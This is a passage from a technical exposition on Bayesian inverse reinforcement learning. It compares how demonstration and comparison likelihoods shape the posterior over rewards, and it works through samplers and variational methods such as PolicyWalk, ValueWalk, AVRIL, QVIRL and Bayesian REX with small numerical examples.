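In the delivery example, one demonstration of route A has likelihood σ(w₁) · σ(−w₂), so the two weights stay independent in the posterior. The density of w₁ is proportional to σ(w₁) exp(−w₁²/2). Since σ(w) is one half plus an odd function, the average of σ(w) under the prior is ½, and the posterior mean of w₁ is

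2 E[w σ(w)] = 2 E[σ(w)(1 − σ(w))] ≈ 0.41,

where E is the average under the standard normal prior and the first equality comes from integration by parts. By symmetry, the posterior mean of both weights is about (0.41, −0.41), very close to the peak at (0.40, −0.40). The standard deviation of each weight falls only from 1 to 0.91, and the probability that the owner wants the parcel delivered rises from 0.50 to 0.68.

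A normal distribution approximates this posterior well, though not exactly. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the Laplace approximation, which centres a normal distribution on the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there. For w₁, this gives a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with the posterior's 0.91. The approximation would be much worse for a posterior with two peaks, because it would describe only the peak it is centred on.

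When transitions are random, the variance argument for demonstrations still holds, because the transition probabilities in the 2008 maximum-entropy formula don't depend on w. But Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published procedure only approximates the gradient in this case, and that exact gradients led to better rewards. With an approximate gradient, a concave likelihood doesn't guarantee a good answer.

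For maximum causal entropy, Gleave and Toyer show that the average log-likelihood equals the demonstrations' average return minus the soft value of the starting state. The soft value is convex because averages and smoothed maxima of convex functions are convex, so the log-likelihood is concave for a linear reward. However, their derivation assumes that the demonstrations reach each next state exactly as often as the transition probabilities predict. With few demonstrations, each step adds the average soft value over the possible next states minus the soft value of the one that occurred. This extra term can curve upward or downward, but it averages out as demonstrations accumulate.

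### Two doors

Bayesian IRL usually assumes a different likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated each action as a Boltzmann choice based on its optimal Q-value, Q*. In its usual form, the log-likelihood of an action is

βQ*(s, a) − log Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)).

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this as the standard model. The proof fails because of the first term. The return of a fixed plan is linear in the rewards, but Q* is the return of the best plan, and which plan is best depends on the reward function. Q* is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which makes it convex in the rewards, as Choi and Kim proved in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). So the log-likelihood is one convex function minus another, which need not be concave.

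Suppose that a person chooses between two doors. Behind the first she can take a red fruit, worth w to her, or a green one, worth −w. Behind the second there is nothing. The robot sees her go through the first door but doesn't see which fruit she takes. The optimal value of the first door is the larger of w and −w, or |w|. With β = 1, the likelihood is therefore

P(first door | w) = e^|w| / (e^|w| + 1) = σ(|w|).

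She probably likes one colour and dislikes the other, but the robot can't tell which. With a standard normal prior, the posterior after one such observation has peaks near 0.40 and −0.40, only 11% higher than the density at 0. Its mean is 0, the value at which she would have had no reason to choose the first door. After ten such observations, the peaks are at about ±1.63 and are 45 times as high as the density at 0. More data of this kind deepen the valley between the peaks without removing either one.

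Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean also has the highest expected return under the posterior. If the robot must fetch a fruit at once, it therefore needs only the mean, which is 0, so either colour is as good a guess as the other. If it can ask her about colours first, the question would be valuable under this posterior but a waste of time under one with a single narrow peak at 0, even though both have the same mean.

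One comparison removes the symmetry. The returns of red and green differ by 2w, so the likelihood of choosing red over green is σ(2w). Multiplying this by the likelihood of the first observation leaves a single peak at about w = 0.71, with 80% of the probability on positive w. *MAVRL* combines its kinds of feedback in the same way, by approximating one posterior that they share.

Ramachandran and Amir give a similar example, in which a high reward in any one of three states would explain the expert's policy. They call the posterior in IRL "typically multimodal", meaning that it usually has several peaks, but they don't prove this. They do prove that their log-likelihood can fall at most 2βNR/(1 − γ) below the straight line between any two of its points, where N is the number of states and R is the largest reward allowed. With 100 states, rewards of up to 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is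 2,000, which would allow the likelihood to drop by a factor of e^2,000 between two equally high peaks. The limit is useful only if the rewards are very small, in which case the likelihood is nearly flat.

Their original formula also differs from the usual one in treating the denominator of the Boltzmann model as a constant, although it depends on the reward function. The log-likelihood is then β times a sum of optimal Q-values, which is convex everywhere. In the two-door example, this would put the peaks at ±1 instead of ±0.40. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, who called this ad hoc choice probably the weakest point of the approach, divide by the sum over actions, as do Choi and Kim.

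### Seeing every choice

Either the unseen fruit or the use of optimal values can be enough to produce the two peaks. Under the maximum-entropy model, if the robot doesn't see the fruit, the likelihood of entering the first door is (e^w + e^(−w)) / (e^w + e^(−w) + 1), which is also lowest at w = 0. With a standard normal prior, four or more such observations produce two peaks. Concavity therefore requires the robot to see the whole path.

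Now suppose the robot sees everything the person does on two trips. She goes through the first door both times, and takes red once and green once. With optimal Q-values, the likelihood is σ(|w|)² · σ(2w) · σ(−2w), and the posterior still has two peaks, at about ±0.29. Because she went in twice, the robot infers that she probably cares about the fruit and picked the wrong colour on one trip. Under the maximum-entropy model, the likelihood of the two trips is 1 / (e^w + e^(−w) + 1)², and the only peak is at 0.

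| What the robot observes | Likelihood used | Posterior peaks | Height of peaks relative to w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First door once, fruit unseen | Optimal Q-values | ±0.40 | 1.11 |
| First door ten times, fruit unseen | Optimal Q-values | ±1.63 | 45 |
| First door once, and red chosen over green | Optimal Q-values and a comparison | 0.71 | 1.68 |
| Two trips, one red and one green | Optimal Q-values | ±0.29 | 1.15 |
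| Two trips, one red and one green | Maximum entropy | 0 | 1 |

The models differ because soft values cancel along a complete path and optimal values don't. When transitions are certain and there is no discounting, the log-probability of an action is its reward plus the soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the present one. Adding up the steps cancels every soft value except the first, which leaves a linear return minus a convex function. In the model with optimal values, Q* contains an ordinary maximum over the next actions, but the denominator at the next step contains a smoothed maximum, so the two don't cancel. The cancellation is a mathematical advantage of the maximum-entropy model, but it doesn't show that people choose that way.

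If the expert never makes mistakes, seeing every choice is enough to rule out separate peaks under a flat prior, even with optimal values. Suppose the second door hides a prize worth 1. A perfect chooser who takes the first door must have w ≥ 1 or w ≤ −1, two separate ranges. If the robot also knows that she would take red, only w ≥ 1 remains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) uses the general form of this result, which goes back to Ng and Russell. If the expert's action in every state is known and optimal, the plan is fixed, and the rewards must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The rewards that satisfy them form a convex set, so a flat prior restricted to that set has no separate peaks.

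Few real demonstrations cover every state, and a perfect expert is a strong assumption. Zhu and colleagues note that if the recorded actions pursue conflicting subgoals, the only solution may be a reward of zero everywhere. They therefore split the record into periods and give each its own reward function. Error-free comparisons don't require a full policy. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* expresses each answer as a linear inequality, so the set of remaining rewards is convex after every answer.

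Without these special conditions, the Bayesian IRL posterior generally has no formula, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Choi and Kim search for its highest peak with a gradient method, but warn that this method may find only a local peak. The next section covers methods that draw samples from the whole distribution.

### Where the contrast weakens

Neural networks make all three kinds of likelihood non-concave in the network's parameters. For example, if a network's reward is u · v · f, where u and v are parameters and f is a single feature, and a person prefers a trajectory with f = 1 to one with f = 0, the likelihood is σ(uv). This is 0.73 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 0.50 halfway between them. Both settings represent the same reward function, so these extra peaks don't mean that the robot is uncertain about what the person wants.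 The likelihood of a comparison is still concave in the returns, whereas the usual Bayesian IRL likelihood can have several peaks even as a function of the rewards themselves.

Allowing for careless answers also breaks the proof for comparisons. With Christiano and colleagues' correction, the likelihood of an answer never falls below 0.05, so the log-likelihood levels off instead of continuing to fall. If answers conflict strongly, the posterior can then have several peaks, each at a reward function that fits some answers and treats the others as careless mistakes.

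A robot learning from comparisons doesn't need to know β if the weights can be any size, because it can estimate the product βw. The value of β matters when the prior limits the size of the weights. Suppose the owner picks A over C in 75 of 100 comparisons, and the robot knows only that β is either 1 or 5. Then w₁ is probably near 1.10 or 0.22, and the posterior has a peak at each. With a continuous prior on β, such peaks tend to merge into one broad range. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalising models, fixes the scale by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. It samples the weights together with the temperature, which is 1/β, and averages over the temperature. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also sample β and the reward function together when learning from demonstrations.

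Comparisons can also produce separate peaks if people can call two options incomparable. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study people who judge several objectives without combining them into one score. A person can prefer either trajectory, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable because each is better in a different respect. Drago and colleagues set conditions on how the answers should behave in extreme cases, and prove that with two or more objectives, no model meeting these conditions has a concave log-likelihood for all four answers.

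The reason is much the same as with the two doors. Suppose the owner calls routes B and C incomparable. That answer fits equally well whether B is much better for parcels and C for flowers, or the other way round. Halfway between these possibilities, the routes are equal on both objectives, and the owner should have called them equivalent. In Drago and colleagues' model, only the "incomparable" answers cause non-concavity, and the extra error from stopping at a local peak is at most proportional to how often people give that answer. With two objectives, they can find the highest peak by dividing the problem into regions that each have a concave log-likelihood, but they leave the case of three or more open. With a single objective and no ties or incomparable answers, their model reduces to Bradley–Terry, and the log-likelihood is concave again.

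## Computing the posterior from demonstrations

The posterior over rewards after a set of demonstrations usually has no closed form, so Bayesian IRL works with samples, typically thousands of reward functions drawn roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. A robot can use these samples to estimate the mean reward, the probability that its owner minds trampled flowers, or how badly a plan could turn out.

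The standard way to draw the samples is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the space of reward functions in many small steps. At each step, it proposes a change and compares the posterior density before and after. It always accepts the change if the density rises, but if the density falls to, say, 80% of its old value, it accepts with probability 0.8. The decision depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so the unknown constant in Bayes' rule cancels.

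Evaluating the posterior density takes the most computation. The prior depends directly on the rewards, but the likelihood depends on the Q-values, and computing Q-values from rewards requires planning.

### Planning inside the loop

Ramachandran and Amir introduced a sampler called PolicyWalk, which moves between points on a grid of reward functions:

1. It picks a random reward function and finds the best policy for it.
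2. It proposes a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. It works out the Q-values for the proposal, planning again if necessary.
4. It computes the likelihood of the demonstrations from these Q-values and multiplies it by the prior.
5. It accepts or rejects the proposal, then returns to step 2.

Suppose the delivery robot is either in the yard or at the door, and in each place it can stay or move to the other. Staying at the door has a reward of 1 per step, the other three actions have a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. Staying at the door forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving there from the yard is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other two actions leave the robot in the yard, so each is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Although the best plan is obvious, value iteration starting from zero needs 44 rounds to get the value of staying at the door to within 1%.

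PolicyWalk avoids some of this work. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are linear in the rewards, so updating them takes little computation. The sampler updates the Q-values of its current policy and plans again only if another action now has a higher value. If a proposal raises the reward for staying in the yard to 0.5, staying is worth 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6. This is still less than 9, so the sampler keeps the old policy. If the proposal raises the reward to 1, staying is worth 9.1 and the sampler has to plan again, though it can start from the old policy.

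This is manageable for small tasks with known transitions, but impractical when planning requires training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such training can easily take hours and a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that with N states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk needs a number of steps proportional to N² if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They regard this condition as harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up without changing the best policy. But shrinking the rewards at a fixed β also flattens the likelihood, so the demonstrations affect the posterior less. Raising β to compensate undoes the guarantee, because the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with β. For the task with 100 states in the previous section,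 the bound contains a factor of e^4,000. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how long PolicyWalk takes when the demonstrations are informative.

In Ramachandran and Amir's experiments, the demonstrators were simulated learners that had not quite finished learning, or planners that looked ahead slightly less far than the task's time horizon. On random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method. They also showed that the reward function Ng and Russell's method returns is the maximum of a Bayesian posterior if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, and the prior is a Laplace distribution, which favours rewards near zero.

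### From Q-values back to rewards

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but the opposite direction needs only one subtraction for each state and action. Rearranging the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-values, gives

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A sampler can therefore propose Q-values, compute the likelihood from them directly, and use this formula to find the rewards that the prior needs. For rewards that depend on both state and action, every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the sampler misses nothing. If rewards depend only on the state, it can propose the value of each state instead.

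In the example with the yard and the door, the Q-values were 10 for staying at the door, 9 for moving there, and 8.1 for the other two actions. The formula gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for staying at the door, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for moving there, and 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for the others.

Suppose the sampler proposes raising the value of moving to the door from 9 to 9.5. The table shows the effect on all four rewards.

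| Action | Old Q-value | Old reward | New Q-value | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door, stay | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| In the yard, move to the door | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| In the yard, stay | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | −0.45 |
| At the door, move to the yard | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | −0.45 |

The last two rewards fall because the value of being in the yard has risen but the values of the actions that lead there have not. With a standard normal prior on each reward, the prior density falls to 0.72 of its old value. If the robot has seen the expert move from the yard to the door once, and β is 1, the likelihood rises from σ(0.9) = 0.71 to σ(1.4) = 0.80. The product of the prior and likelihood ratios is 0.81, so the sampler accepts the proposal with that probability, without doing any planning.

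The prior is a density over rewards, but the sampler moves through Q-values, so it has to multiply the density by the determinant of the matrix that turns small changes in Q-values into changes in rewards. In the example, the determinant is 0.1 wherever the best plan is to go to the door and stay, and 0.01 wherever the best plan is to stay put in either place. The proposal above leaves the best plan unchanged, so the determinant cancels. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced this kind of sampler, reports that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference in practice. But in this example, leaving it out would give staying put ten times too much weight relative to going to the door, so that finding can't be true in general.

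The reversal also doesn't guarantee a posterior with a single peak. The log-likelihood is concave in the Q-values, but the prior now contains the maximum over next actions, which can create separate peaks as it did in the likelihood.

### Why the prior matters so much

The likelihood of an action depends only on the Q-values in the state where the expert took it. A learner that fitted Q-values to the likelihood alone would only copy the expert's actions, without using the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities enter through the prior on rewards, which links the Q-values of each state to those of the next.

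The same structure appears in a method that doesn't compute a posterior at all. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single network to output Q-values, using the smoothed maximum V(s) from soft value iteration. In one version, which uses only recorded demonstrations, the loss is the average over the expert's steps of

−[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) [Q(s, a) − γV(s′)]².

The first bracket is the log-probability of the expert's action, so maximizing the first term makes the policy imitate the expert. The second bracket is the reward implied by the Q-values, and the penalty keeps it small, much as a normal prior would. A larger α allows larger rewards. The method avoids both planning and the game between two networks used in adversarial methods. With suitable penalties, the objective is concave in a table of Q-values, but not in the parameters of a network.

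IQ-Learn imitates experts well. After one demonstration, a simulated humanoid scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, its implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But it gives a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards depend on the environment's transitions. In the example with the yard and the door, suppose that a stiff gate makes the robot's move to the door fail half the time. The same Q-values now imply a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 9.5 = 0.45 for attempting the move, instead of 0, although the owner's wishes haven't changed. Anyone who wants to use the estimate elsewhere therefore has to extract the rewards in the original environment first.

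### The economists' version

Economists faced the same computational burden of repeated planning in the 1980s, when they began to estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices. In their models, a person always chooses the action with the highest value, but each action's value includes a random "shock" that the researcher can't see. If the shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the extreme value distribution, the person's choices look to the researcher like Boltzmann choices.

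John Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm searches for the reward weights that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, and solves the planning problem for each set of weights it tries. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) prove that the algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

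In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the inner planning problem. Their conditional choice probability method first estimates the expert's policy from the data, for example by counting how often the expert took each action in each state. It then assumes that the expert will keep following this estimated policy. For a fixed policy, the expected number of future visits to each state doesn't depend on the rewards, so the method can compute these numbers once. After that, finding the Q-values for new reward weights takes only a matrix multiplication. PolicyWalk also relies on Q-values being linear in the reward weights for a fixed policy, but it has to change its policy whenever another action becomes better.

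A later refinement, nested pseudo-likelihood, uses the fitted rewards to improve the estimated policy and then repeats the procedure, usually fewer than ten times. It converges to Rust's answer if the first estimate of the policy is close enough.

In a simulated world with 4,096 states, Sanghvi and colleagues found that maximum causal entropy IRL took almost three hours, nested pseudo-likelihood took 341 seconds, and Hotz and Miller's method took 104 seconds. All three recovered similar rewards when there were many demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the two faster methods did worse on a task with three informative features: path, obstacle and goal. Maximum causal entropy IRL needs only the total feature counts, and a few demonstrations are enough to show that the expert avoids obstacles. Hotz and Miller's method relies on estimates of what the expert would do in individual states, many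 of which the expert has never visited.

These methods also return a single best estimate. A Bayesian sampler that works with Q-values similarly starts from quantities close to the observed choices, but it draws many sets of Q-values instead of estimating one policy.

### ValueWalk

ValueWalk, the sampler from *Walking the Values*, also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the gradient of the posterior to find proposals that are far from the current sample but still probable. This is possible because the calculation from Q-values to rewards is simple enough to differentiate, at least if a smoothed maximum replaces the exact one. PolicyWalk instead proposes neighbouring grid points, so its samples are nearly copies of one another.

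Because of this difference, a fair comparison has to use the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. The table gives the seconds per effective sample on three grids. The middle row is a version of PolicyWalk that also uses HMC.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
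| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Using HMC makes sampling about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values makes it a further 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' samples, as expected if both draw from the same posterior.

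The expert starts in the top left corner of this nine-state grid and heads for a goal in the top right corner, where the task ends with a reward of 10. The direct route passes through a hazard with a reward of −30, so the expert goes around it. The prior on each reward was normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. After 50 steps of demonstration, the posterior for the hazard's reward was strongly skewed, which a normal distribution can't represent. Nearly all the probability was on reward functions that gave the hazard a lower reward than the two squares below it.

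The goal's reward was more ambiguous. It could be positive or mildly negative, because reaching the goal ends the task and the expert might only want to escape the other squares. If every other square gives a reward of −1 per step and γ is 0.9, never reaching the goal is worth −10, so the expert would still prefer to enter a goal with a reward of −5. In the samples, the goal's reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too. Separate intervals for each square would not show this link. A robot told only that the goal's reward might be negative could avoid the goal and wander on squares that are even worse.

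When there are too many states for a table, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. On three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, it reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, an approximate method, but training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. ValueWalk had no model of the transitions in these experiments, so it used the one recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states. This makes its samples less exact than those on the small grids.

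### AVRIL and its false confidence

AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced, uses variational inference. Instead of drawing samples, this technique picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. AVRIL uses one network to output a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and another to output Q-values. For each step of the demonstrations, from state s and action a to state s′ and action a′, it maximises

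log P(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

where q is the approximate posterior for the reward. The first term makes the Q-values fit the expert's actions. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The third ties the networks together by requiring the reward that the Q-values imply to be probable under q. The number λ sets the strength of this tie.

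Both networks train together in a single run, without any planning. Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to hospital records, where trying out a policy on patients would be unethical. It learned to predict when intensive care doctors put patients on a ventilator or gave them antibiotics, and was the most accurate of the methods they compared. The inferred reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average. That is medically sensible, but nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so this test can't show whether AVRIL's uncertainty is right.

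Chan and van der Schaar call their use of a single Q-function "theoretically suspect". Each reward function has its own Q-values, so a distribution over rewards should come with a distribution over Q-values. If the Q-values are fixed, the Bellman equation allows only one reward for each action. Any uncertainty left in AVRIL's posterior therefore comes from how loosely λ ties the two networks together.

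A short calculation shows how much λ matters. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and q is normal with variance v. If the implied reward equals the mean of q, the only terms in AVRIL's objective that depend on v are

−½(v − log v) − ½λ log v,

and they are highest at v = 1 − λ. At λ = 0 the posterior is as wide as the prior, at λ = 0.9 its variance is 0.1, and at λ = 1 it collapses to a point. More demonstrations of the same step multiply all these terms equally, so they don't change v. The width of a proper posterior would depend on the evidence instead of on a setting that the designer chose.

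Experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show the same sensitivity to λ. On a grid with nine states, the rewards should have had standard deviations between 40 and 64 in the states where AVRIL was most overconfident. AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states with λ = 0.2, and below 0.001 in eight with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the same as the prior.

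### A distribution over Q-values

QVIRL, introduced in an August 2026 paper, keeps the speed of variational inference but gives the Q-values their own distribution. For each action in each state, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation, and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Two Q-values are highly correlated if their embeddings are close together.

These correlations are essential because there can be good evidence about a reward even when both Q-values are very uncertain. Suppose the value of moving to the door and the value of being there each have a standard deviation of 5. The reward for moving is the first value minus 0.9 times the second. The reward's standard deviation would be 6.7 if the two values were independent, but it is only 0.8 if their correlation is 0.99. A method that ignored correlations would therefore greatly overstate the uncertainty about this reward.

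QVIRL uses the Bellman equation again to get a distribution over rewards. The equation includes the maximum of several normally distributed Q-values, which is not itself normally distributed. QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution that has approximately the same mean and variance, using a formula from 1961. For two actions whose Q-values are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler version of QVIRL uses only the action with the highest mean, so here it would use a mean of 0. This undervalues the next state, so it overestimates the reward for getting there. The paper nevertheless recommends starting with the simpler version, which also works well in most cases.

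QVIRL's training objective has two parts, the log-probability of the expert's actions and a penalty for moving away from the prior on rewards. This objective differs slightly from that of standard variational inference, which averages the log-likelihood over the uncertain Q-values. QVIRL averages the likelihood first and then takes the logarithm, which penalises wide distributions less. Its answer is therefore not guaranteed to be the closest normal distribution to the true posterior, and the support for the method comes from experiments.

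The main test used 100 random grids of 64 states, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps. Samples from ValueWalk served as the reference. The distance in the table is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn a method's posterior into the reference. Returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Distance from the reference | Return when maximising the mean | Return when cautious |
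|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 0 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 0.49 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 1.70 | −22.2 | 36.7 |

AVRIL is clearly overconfident, even though its λ was tuned on separate grids to match the reference as closely as possible. QVIRL's 90% is weak evidence that it learned something close to the right posterior. The true rewards were drawn from the methods' prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also score 90%. QVIRL's distance from the reference and its returns are better evidence.

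The last column is for policies that maximise the average return over the worst tenth of the plausible reward functions. A small grid in the paper shows why a robot might want such a policy. The robot knows every reward except that of one square, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. One demonstration is consistent with the square being harmless or bad. The shortcut is worth 8.0 when judged by the mean reward, and going around is worth 5.2. But the shortcut is worth only 2.7 when judged by the mean minus two standard deviations, so a cautious robot goes around. A method with a single reward estimate can't distinguish between these two criteria.

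QVIRL was less successful at cautious planning on the 100 grids. Under the reference posterior, switching to the cautious policy reduced its average return from 106 to 90 and barely raised its return in the worst tenth of cases, from 49.0 to 49.7. ValueWalk's cautious policy gained a little more in the worst cases and lost much less on average. This suggests that QVIRL describes the middle of the posterior better than the extremes, on which cautious planning depends.

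In the simulated lunar lander and a motorway driving task, QVIRL came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn or direct copying needed, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up once they had 15 demonstrations in the lander task and three in the driving task. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations per game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn and −5.2 and 658 for AVRIL. So QVIRL provides a posterior with little or no loss in performance. Its average log-probability for the expert's actions in new demonstrations was −2.1 in Pong and −5.2 in Space Invaders, better than any other method tested. But both games have six actions, so if these are averages per action, assigning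 every action equal probability would do better, scoring −1.8. The network may choose actions well enough to win without accurately predicting how often the expert takes each one.

### Choosing where the expert starts

Active learning is possible with demonstrations as well as comparisons, because the robot can choose the state from which the expert begins. The robot looks for a starting state where it expects to learn the most about the reward from the expert's next few actions. To do this, it needs a good measure of its uncertainty.

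On random grids, the robot could request up to 30 demonstrations of five steps each. It learned almost as quickly with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, but with AVRIL it stopped improving after about ten requests. A posterior that is narrow for reasons other than the data gives the robot little indication of which demonstration to request next. In the lunar lander task, choosing starting states with QVIRL worked substantially better than choosing them at random. The robot chose from 100 states taken from the expert's own flights, so it didn't have to find useful situations itself.

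### What QVIRL assumes

A normal distribution has one peak and no skew, so it can't represent the two-door posterior from the previous section, where the person likes either red fruit or green fruit, or the skewed posterior over the hazard's reward in ValueWalk's grid. In QVIRL's nine-state test, the Q-values were close to normally distributed, but several of the rewards were visibly skewed. Samplers such as ValueWalk are still useful for checking whether it is reasonable to assume a normal distribution on a small version of a task.

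QVIRL also needs data from states the expert didn't visit. The prior affects training only at states in the data, so with demonstrations alone, nothing trains the network to be uncertain elsewhere, where uncertainty matters most. The paper recommends adding other trajectories, such as the robot's own attempts. That requires a simulator or permission to experiment, and neither was available in AVRIL's hospital application.

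On small grids, QVIRL can apply the prior to every state at once, and Bayes' rule then fixes the prior's weight relative to the demonstrations. In larger tasks, QVIRL applies the prior to small batches of states, and the designer has to choose the weight. The paper criticises AVRIL for depending on λ, but this weight could also make QVIRL's posterior too wide or too narrow. The coverage tests all used small grids, where this problem doesn't arise.

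The designer must also set the rationality coefficient β. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best with a β that understated the expert's reliability, and overestimating β was generally worse than slightly underestimating it.

There is still little evidence from large tasks. The pixel experiments covered only Pong and Space Invaders, and the researchers designed a prior by hand for each game, including which image features should make two situations likely to have similar rewards. Training on a single graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders, far less than a sampler that planned at every step would need. But a likelihood based on comparisons, which the next section covers, avoids planning without approximating the Q-values.

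## Bayesian inference from comparisons, tested against demonstrations

The likelihood of a comparison depends only on the returns of two recorded trajectories, so a sampler can compute it without planning. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used this to build Bayesian REX in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. It extends T-REX by inferring a full posterior over reward functions instead of a single one. They compared it with Bayesian IRL on the same tasks, which makes their paper the clearest direct test of comparisons against demonstrations.

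### Sampling only the last layer

Bayesian REX takes a set of trajectories and a list of pairs in which one trajectory is better than the other. The version for Atari games works from the pixels on the screen, in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to summarise each screen as 64 numbers, which serve as features. It trains on T-REX's ranking loss and on four tasks that need no human labels: predicting which action came between two screens, predicting what comes next, estimating how many steps apart two screens are, and redrawing a screen from its features.
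2. The program freezes the features. The reward of a state s is then w · φ(s), where φ(s) holds the 64 features and w holds the weights in the network's last layer.
3. For each trajectory, the program adds up the features of all the states and stores the total, Φ. The trajectory's return is w · Φ, whatever the weights are.
4. MCMC samples w. Each proposal needs only the returns w · Φ and the Bradley–Terry probability of each answer.

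In the delivery example, the stored totals are (1, 0) for route A, (1, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. Suppose the owner prefers A to both B and C, the prior is uniform, and the sampler is at w = (0.8, −0.6). The likelihood is σ(0.6) · σ(0.8), or 0.45. A proposal of (0.8, 0.6) has a likelihood of σ(−0.6) · σ(0.8), or 0.24, so the sampler accepts it with probability 0.55. Both vectors have length 1 because Bayesian REX keeps w at that length to fix the scale of the rewards.

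These simplifications affect how wide the posterior is. Since the length of w and the value of β are both fixed, doubling every feature has the same effect as doubling β, so the size of the features determines the assumed reliability of the labels. The method also fits the features to the same labels it later uses to sample the weights, then treats the features as certain, which tends to make the posterior too narrow.

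A good way to detect overconfidence is to check a model's calibration, for example whether about 80% of the answers it predicts with 80% probability turn out right. Zhou and Biyik, whose newer method isn't limited to the last layer, include this check in their tests on 12 simulated tasks.

The features also limit how good the posterior can be. When Brown and colleagues left the ranking loss out of the pretraining, the policies scored 0 in the racing game Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider, a shooting game in which the full method scored over 5,000.

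### The cost of a sample

Suppose there are m trajectories of T steps each, and the sampler draws N samples. Let |R| be the amount of computation needed to pass one state through the whole network, and k the number of features. If a proposal could change any part of the network, the program would have to pass all mT states through it again for each of the N samples. The cost would grow as

O(mTN|R|).

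With frozen features, the mT passes happen only once. After that, each proposal takes k multiplications for each of the m stored totals, so the cost grows as

O(mT|R| + mkN).

For example, with 12 trajectories of 1,000 steps, 100,000 samples and 64 features, the first approach needs 1.2 billion passes through the network. The second needs 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications, which a laptop can do quickly. Neither approach requires planning, which takes up most of the computation in standard Bayesian IRL.

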